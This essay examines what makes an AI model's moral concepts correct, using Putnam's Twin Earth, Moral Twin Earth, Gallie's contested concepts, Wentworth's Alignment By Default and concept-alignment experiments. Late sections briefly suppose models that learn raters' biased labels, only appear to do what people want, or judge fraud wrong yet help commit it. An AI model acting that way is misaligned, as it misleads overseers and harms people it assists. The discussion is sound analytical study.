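Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagined a planet called Twin Earth that is almost exactly like ours. The liquid in its lakes tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the inhabitants call it "water", but it is a different compound, which Putnam abbreviates as XYZ. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" meant the same on both planets, but after analysing the liquid they would report that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ.

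In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Yet Putnam argues that the word "water" already referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, even for two people with the same thoughts. When someone points to a glass and calls the contents water, she means the same liquid as most of what people around her call water, and scientists may take a long time to work out what that liquid is. If a ship had brought a barrel of XYZ to London in 1750, everyone there could have called it water and been wrong. Chemists a century later could have corrected them without changing the meaning of the word.

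A model trained on English text from 1750 would have agreed with the Londoners about the barrel and been wrong too. A probe couldn't have revealed the error. If the texts on the two planets were word for word the same, identical networks trained on them would have identical activations, but on Putnam's account "water" would refer to H₂O for one network and XYZ for the other. Whether the concept is correct therefore depends partly on which liquid is on the planet.

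### "Good" on Moral Twin Earth

Some philosophers think moral words refer to things the way "water" does. On their view, "good" refers to whichever natural property regulates how people use the word. A natural property is one that scientists could in principle study, such as producing happiness. In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected with a thought experiment about a second planet, Moral Twin Earth.

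*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* gives an example with two communities that both use "good" to decide what to do and whom to resent. On Earth, people call an option good if it produces the most happiness overall. On Moral Twin Earth, they call it good if they could want everybody to act on the same principle. An Earthling says it would be good to kill one innocent person to save five, and a Twin Earthling says it wouldn't. If "good" worked like "water", they would be talking about different properties, and both could be right. Horgan and Timmons find it far more natural to say that the two disagree.

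The problem also arises on Earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* points out that different properties seem to regulate moral words in different human societies. If those properties fixed what the words meant, people from different societies could never disagree about morality.

Critics have challenged the thought experiment in several ways. According to *Moore on Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons leave out too much detail, and once we fill it in, the Twin Earthlings either agree with us or are not making moral judgements. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) examines another response, which is to accept that the two communities don't disagree, however odd that sounds. Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, argues that our intuitions about an imaginary language none of us speaks are not evidence of what English words mean.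 *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth* (2015) defends the intuitions against a different attempt to explain them away.

Even if Dowell is right, people settle questions about "water" and "wrong" differently. *Good on Twin Earth* observes that we defer to scientists about the true nature of water, but change our minds about what is good or just by changing our moral theory.

Now consider a model whose word "wrong" tracks slightly different features from ours. It calls an act wrong only if somebody gets hurt, so it sees nothing wrong with secretly reading a friend's diary and never being found out. There are at least three ways to describe it:

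- If the features that regulate the model's own use fix what its word means, it is right about its own property, and we need a translation.
- If its word gets its meaning from ours, the model is simply mistaken about what we call wrong. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to the same trees as everybody else's.
- If Horgan and Timmons are right, the model disagrees with us about the diary, and we might be the ones who are mistaken.

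The third description seems natural only if the model uses "wrong" for the same purposes as we do, such as deciding what to do and what to criticise. A classifier that only labels stories "wrong" may not be making moral judgements. *Moore on Twin Earth* describes some possible Twin Earthlings in the same way.

### Three views of what makes a moral concept correct

Which concept of "wrong" is correct depends on what moral claims are, so these cases don't settle the question. Three views of moral claims lead to quite different tests.

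| View | When a concept of "wrong" is correct | What agreement with people shows |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | It picks out the acts that really are wrong | Fallible evidence of correctness |
| Relativism | It fits the standards of the relevant society | Strong evidence, if the people belong to that society |
| Expressivism | There is no moral fact for it to match | That the model can predict people's attitudes |

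Moral realists hold that moral claims report facts and that some of these claims are true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), many realists think we can find out which are true by starting with judgements about particular acts, looking for principles that explain them, and revising whichever fits worst, much as scientists adjust theories and observations to each other. A realist could therefore accept human labels as evidence but give less weight to those that self-interest or strong emotion has probably distorted. Consistency tests can also expose errors. Some realists compare goodness to health, which we recognise by its usual causes and effects, but a researcher testing a model this way would first have to decide what the effects of goodness are.

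A relativist can treat the surveys of social norms as tests of correctness, as long as the answers come from the right society. But people can misapply their own standards, so their answers may not reflect what their society's standards imply. A careful relativist would therefore also want to know whether the respondents had the facts right and had thought about the question.

Expressivists hold that calling an act wrong expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than reporting a fact. For them, the most relevant test is whether a model's choices match its moral judgements. They can still say that a model's verdict is mistaken, and even that "cruelty is wrong" is true, because on one common account calling a claim true only repeats the claim. But in saying so they are taking a moral stand, and they don't think an experiment on the model could prove it.

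### When the majority approves of slavery

A society could enslave a tenth of its people while nearly everyone else considers this acceptable. Researchers there might ask a random sample of people whether each of 1,000 acts is wrong, including owning a slave, and use the majority's answers as the answer key. A model that matched every answer would score 100%. A model that condemned slavery but matched the other 999 answers would score 99.9%, and the researchers would record its answer on slavery as an error.

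A realist who thinks slavery is wrong will say the second model did better on that question. The enslaved people in the sample may well have said that slavery was wrong, but they were outvoted. Asking the models to predict the whole distribution of answers would keep the dissent in the answer key, but it wouldn't show that the dissenters were right.

A relativist who equates a society's standards with majority opinion has to say that the first model made no mistake about that society. Other relativists could instead say that the slaveholders were wrong by their own standards. Perhaps they too believed that nobody should suffer for something they haven't done, and excused slavery only because of false beliefs about the people they enslaved. Some realists similarly trace much moral disagreement to disagreement about non-moral facts. A useful test, then, would be to correct the false beliefs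 and see whether the model's verdict changes. But the test would miss slaveholders who had all the facts and consistently didn't care.

An expressivist can condemn slavery as strongly as anyone and say that the whole majority was wrong. Expressivists differ from others only in what they think that condemnation is.

We may be in a similar position today. "Wrong" and "what most people now call wrong" are different concepts, but if we score models by how often they agree with people, a model with either concept gets the same score on every case where the majority is right. On the remaining cases, the model that learned "what most people now call wrong" scores higher. But a model that disagrees with its raters may be mistaken, since there are many more ways to be mistaken than to be right. A researcher would have to judge whether the model's reasons for disagreeing are good.

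### Concepts that people never stop disputing

Almost everyone now agrees on who was mistaken about slavery. But *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) describes concepts, such as art and democracy, that people dispute endlessly, using respectable arguments to support their positions.

Gallie imagines a sport something like skittles. Teams bowl at targets, but nobody keeps score and there are no official judges. The champions are whichever team plays the game *best*. One team relies on speed, others on direction, height or spin, and each has supporters who call it the true champions. The supporters all know that others disagree, and they try to win them over.

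Gallie lists five conditions for a concept of this kind:

1. It gives credit for some valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can reasonably rank the importance of those parts in different ways.
4. What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept, and has some grasp of their criteria.

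One objection is that the supporters are talking about different things, fast bowling and straight bowling, and should use different words. Gallie replies that all the teams developed their styles by imitating one original team, or exemplar, whose way of playing they all accept as the way to play. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, considers the exemplar the key to the theory and compares it with Putnam's account of water. A liquid is water if it is the same substance as the samples in our lakes. On Evnine's reading, a movement is Christian if it is the true heir of a tradition that includes Jesus and the Bible. The Christian left and the Christian right both claim to be that heir, so neither will accept another name.

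Here too, averaging people's views can produce a concept that nobody holds. A model that rated bowlers for moderate speed and moderate spin would have a concept of "the champions" that no supporter shares. It would do better to learn how each side weighs these qualities and what they are all trying to live up to. Bowker (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, stresses that on Gallie's account the disagreement is a feature of the concept, not a defect that a sharper definition would fix. So a model that treated one party's definition of democracy as the only correct one would have missed that its meaning is contested, which competent users of the concept know.

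Not every moral concept is essentially contested, though Evnine complains that commentators often assume most ethical and political concepts are. "Fair" might qualify, but it is hard to name an exemplar that everyone who uses the word "wrong" is trying to follow.

### Learning values the way a model learns "tree"

If nobody can write down a reliable answer key for human values, perhaps a model will learn them anyway. Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, argues that this is plausible, and attaches rough odds to the main steps:

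1. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains everything there is to know about the trees, but it doesn't mark out which molecules make up a tree. In the same way, a simulation of every molecule in some people would contain their values without marking them out.
2. Neural networks that learn to predict their data do mark out trees. Researchers can find a neuron or a direction that responds to them.
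3. The reason is that "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a summary of the information about one part of the world that matters far away from it. The position of each molecule in an oak makes no predictable difference to somebody across the valley, but the size of the oak might. A system that can't keep track of every molecule needs summaries like this.
4. "Human" is a natural abstraction too, and people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. So a system trained to predict the world will probably end up with a simple representation of human values (about 70%).
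5. If people then train the system on rough examples of what they want, it can do well by using the representation it already has (10–20%, if step 4 holds).

Multiplying the odds gives 7% to 14%, and Wentworth puts the whole path at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. A commenter on the post illustrates the last step with a stranger who shares no language with you and points to two power outlets. You would assume the stranger meant power outlets, not "places that one should avoid touching with a screwdriver", although both descriptions fit the examples.

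**Values vary between cultures.** People everywhere recognise trees, but they differ widely about what matters. A model can still learn each culture's values, because it has to predict what people in all of them write. The online post *Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?* argues that "betrayal" and "fairness" are like "tree" for such a model, because even if these concepts are fuzzy, it is hard to imagine a simpler way to predict what people do. Recent models successfully predict what Americans find appropriate, which fits this argument well.

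A model that has learned the values of a hundred cultures still needs something other than prediction to determine which to act on. The commenter who discussed power outlets distinguishes two meanings of "human values". One is what people ordinarily mean by the phrase, which is full of contradictions and which a model could learn without any help from natural abstractions. The other is what an ideal philosopher would conclude after long reflection. That might be a better target, but the commenter would not recognise ten examples of it. A model could learn the ordinary meaning from a slaveholding society's writings without learning what the philosopher would conclude.

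**The things people value may be natural categories even if their values are not.** Two people can have the same concepts of "oak" and "road" and disagree about whether to cut down an oak to build a road. Wentworth largely accepts this. In later comments on the post, he is confident that the *inputs* to human values, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident that the values themselves are.

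Another commenter replies that the argument can still hold despite the concession, because it only requires values to be simpler to express in the concepts a model has already learned than in its raw data. "Don't fell old oaks for roads" is a short rule for a system that has the concepts "oak" and "road", but a very long one when written in terms of pixels. A system with those concepts should therefore need fewer examples to learn the rule. This seems right, but the system would still need some examples, and those have to come from people.

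Whether a model learns the same concept as people may also depend on what it uses the concept for. The student paper *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that advanced AI systems will keep roughly human concepts of everyday objects, but are less likely to keep concepts that people invent for a purpose. Nobody would come up with "pawn" unless they were already making up a game. "Fair" may be partly like that. A system that never had to share anything might need the concept only to predict people who do, and would then learn only what people *call* fair.

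**A system may learn what raters say is wrong.** Suppose that raters label 1,000 acts as wrong or not wrong, and get 950 right. If the 50 mistakes are random slips, no system can predict them, so a system that tracks what is wrong will do as well as any. But if all 50 come from a shared habit, such as excusing cruelty when it is polite, a system that predicts the raters' labels scores 1,000, while a system that tracks wrongness scores 950. Training would favour the system that predicts the labels, and so would a test that used new labels from the same raters.

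Wentworth answers that the labels might be good enough to point the system towards human values but too noisy for it to work out how the raters behave. He admits that there may be no such middle ground. He also expects people to try various training methods and keep the systems that seem to behave well, which could select for systems that only appear to do what people want. This is the weakest part of the argument, as his own odds for step 5 suggest.

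### Do concepts have to come before values?

Wentworth's argument starts with concepts and moves to values. *Concept Alignment*, by Rane and colleagues, defends the same order, and one of its examples shows why the order can matter. A young child watches an adult pour equal amounts of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and believes the tall glass holds more. The child and the adult might both want equal shares and still quarrel over the juice, because they have different concepts of quantity.

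A companion paper tests the idea with a program that infers what people want from what they do. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, describe a woman called Alice who wants coffee. She may prefer a bakery or a fast-food restaurant. On some maps, the only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building, and Alice may not realise that she can walk through it. Four combinations are possible:

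| What Alice prefers | Knows about unlocked buildings? | Where she goes if a street leads to the bakery | Where she goes if only an unlocked building does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | Bakery | Bakery |
| Bakery | No | Bakery | Fast food |
| Fast food | Yes | Fast food | Fast food |
| Fast food | No | Fast food | Fast food |

The experiment used three mazes that worked like these maps. In the hardest case, the simulated walker went to the equivalent of the bakery in the only maze where an ordinary route led there, and to the other goal in the remaining two. Only the second row fits that behaviour. A standard program assumes that the walker knows the whole maze, so it estimates *P*(*R* | *ζ*), the probability of a preference *R* given the path *ζ*. It confidently inferred the wrong preference because the walker had chosen the other goal in two of the three mazes. A program that estimated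 *P*(*R*, *T̃* | *ζ*), where *T̃* is the walker's beliefs about the maze, inferred the correct preference.

Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the hardest of the four scenarios, 70% inferred the right preference, and in the other three at least 98% did. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the second program's and at 0.76 with the first's, but each correlation is based on only those four scenarios.

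The paper also gives an upper limit on how much the choice of program can matter in the real maze:

*γ* |*R*|ₘₐₓ / (1 − *γ*)² × (the largest difference between the real maze and the walker's idea of it)

Here |*R*|ₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward and *γ* is the weight of a reward one step later relative to one now. The multiplier *γ*/(1 − *γ*)² is 90 when *γ* is 0.9 and 9,900 when it is 0.99, so the potential harm is much greater when the distant future counts for more. The limit is a worst case and doesn't estimate the usual harm.

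The experiment supports a slightly different claim from the one in the title. The successful program knew about the passages all along, so it did not share the walker's concepts. It only had to take into account that the walker might not know about them. Rane and colleagues also told the program in advance which concept might be missing, and they acknowledge that in real life it could be any of countless concepts.

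It is also harder to settle concepts before values when the concepts are moral. The adult can explain volume to the child without mentioning who deserves what. But two people can agree on every fact about a teasing remark and its effects and still disagree about whether it was cruel. Getting them to share a concept of cruelty would mean settling part of their disagreement about values.

### Having a concept of good and being guided by it

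A model could have the right concept of good without acting on it. Wentworth thinks a system is likely to learn a representation of human values but much less likely to act on them.

Philosophers have long argued about a human version of this problem: the amoralist, who judges that killing is wrong but doesn't care. Judgement internalists think no such person can exist, because anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong has at least some motivation to avoid it. In their view, the apparent amoralist is only reporting what other people call "wrong". Externalists think amoralists are possible. They can point out that a severely depressed person may still know that she ought to help a friend but feel no inclination to do it.

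A model might correctly label a fraud as wrong and then help to commit it. An externalist would say that the model may have the concept but lack the motive to act on it. An internalist would treat the help as evidence that it never had the concept, however accurate its labels were. Both could still agree on an experiment in which a researcher changes the model's judgement of an act, keeps its other beliefs the same, and checks whether its choices change too. If its choices don't change, making its labels more accurate won't make the model safer to rely on.
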